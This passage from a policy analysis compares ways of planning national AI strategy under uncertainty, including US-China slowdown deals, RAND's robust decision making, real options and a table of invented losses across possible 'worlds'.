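An agreement between the United States and China to slow down would affect several of the linked uncertainties at once. If both sides slow down, being a month behind matters less, so China has less reason to race and the United States has less reason to fear that China will catch up. Sullivan and Feldman think such a deal would be fragile in World One, where breaking it could bring a huge advantage, but more viable in World Three, because both countries would see how easily the technology could reach terrorists and rogue states.

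Chip controls could help sustain an agreement, because a follower with fewer chips needs longer to catch up in secret. But China might demand looser controls in return for signing. Washington would then have to make up for the looser controls, for instance with inspections of data centres or a joint limit on new chips.

### Betting on one forecast, or on none

*Robust decision making*, a method from the RAND Corporation, starts with plans instead of a forecast. Analysts test each plan under many sets of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, and try to improve it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with planning for a single best-estimate future. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) adds that predictions can undermine trust when events are certain to surprise both experts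 and officials.

Suppose a government can choose a crash programme to develop frontier AI, a plan that only spreads existing AI, or a mixed plan that secures models, funds some frontier research and prepares to expand it. The losses below are invented.

| Plan | Loss in World One | Loss in any other world | Expected loss, independent | Expected loss, usual links | Expected loss, fast progress goes with easy copying |
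|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 0 | 15 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 12.6 |
| Spread existing AI | 40 | 0 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Mixed | 12 | 3 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

A planner who takes World One as the base case would choose the crash programme, and one who takes World Eight would only spread existing AI. The mixed plan isn't the best choice in either world, but it has the lowest expected loss in all three columns. It remains the best plan when the probability of World One is between about 10 and 50 percent.

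Some users of RAND's method skip probabilities and look for a plan that does well enough in as many futures as possible, which Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, call robust satisficing. If the largest acceptable loss is 12, only the mixed plan passes in every world. If the limit is 15, the crash programme passes too, although it does badly in seven of the eight. The result therefore depends largely on the limit. Comparing plans by counting the worlds in which they pass also gives every world the same weight, which tacitly brings back the assumption of independence.

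*Real options* analysis, a method from finance, puts a value on being able to decide later. Suppose a frontier programme costs 12 and brings a benefit of 30 if AI is heading for superintelligence, but nothing otherwise. With even odds, starting now is worth 3 on average. Paying 1 now for permits and power connections, then starting a year later only if AI turns out to be heading for superintelligence, is worth 8 on average.

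That assumes a year's delay does no harm. If the delay reduces the benefit by more than 10, starting at once is better. The option is therefore least reliable in a fast takeoff, when the government would most want to use it. Officials could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to expand when they see an early signal, such as a sharp rise in how much AI speeds up research, without waiting for proof. They would also have to consider how China sees the preparations, since it might mistake an option to race for a decision to race.

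### If the signs are too uncertain to use

A sceptic could reply that nobody has measured any of these links, and that two of them might run in the opposite direction from the one usually assumed. A story in which each event leads to the next also tends to seem more likely than it is, even though each added step makes it less likely. Planners who treated the eight worlds as equally likely might at least remember how little they know.

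This is a good reason not to rely on any one column of figures. If both disputed links are reversed, the expected loss from being unprepared for World One falls to 1.8, and insurance that costs 3 is no longer worth buying. The estimate of that loss should therefore be a range from 1.8 to 4.5, which still assumes even odds and takes the strength of the links as given.

But a planner doesn't always need to know the signs of the links. If both disputed links are reversed, the plan that only spreads existing AI has an expected loss of 3.7, slightly better than the mixed plan's 3.8. With the usual links, the spreading-only plan's expected loss is 8.9, much worse than the mixed plan's 5.0. Choosing the mixed plan by mistake therefore adds about 0.1 to the expected loss, compared with 3.9 for choosing the spreading-only plan by mistake.

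Several actual policies also help however these uncertainties resolve. If fast progress makes copying harder, security for model weights protects a secret lead. If fast progress makes copying easier, theft may be one reason, and the same security gives defenders more time. Protection against AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks is useful whether dangerous models spread within months or years. A channel for reporting incidents helps whether China is racing or waiting. Private tests would help to settle the disputed signs of the links.

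Open release, permanent chip controls and a slowdown by one country could each help if the link has one sign and do harm if it has the other. A government that uses them should start small where it can and decide beforehand what evidence would make it stop. With chip controls, for example, it could watch whether China's largest training runs shrink before its chip factories catch up. Open release allows no such trial period, so the government needs the evidence before it goes ahead.
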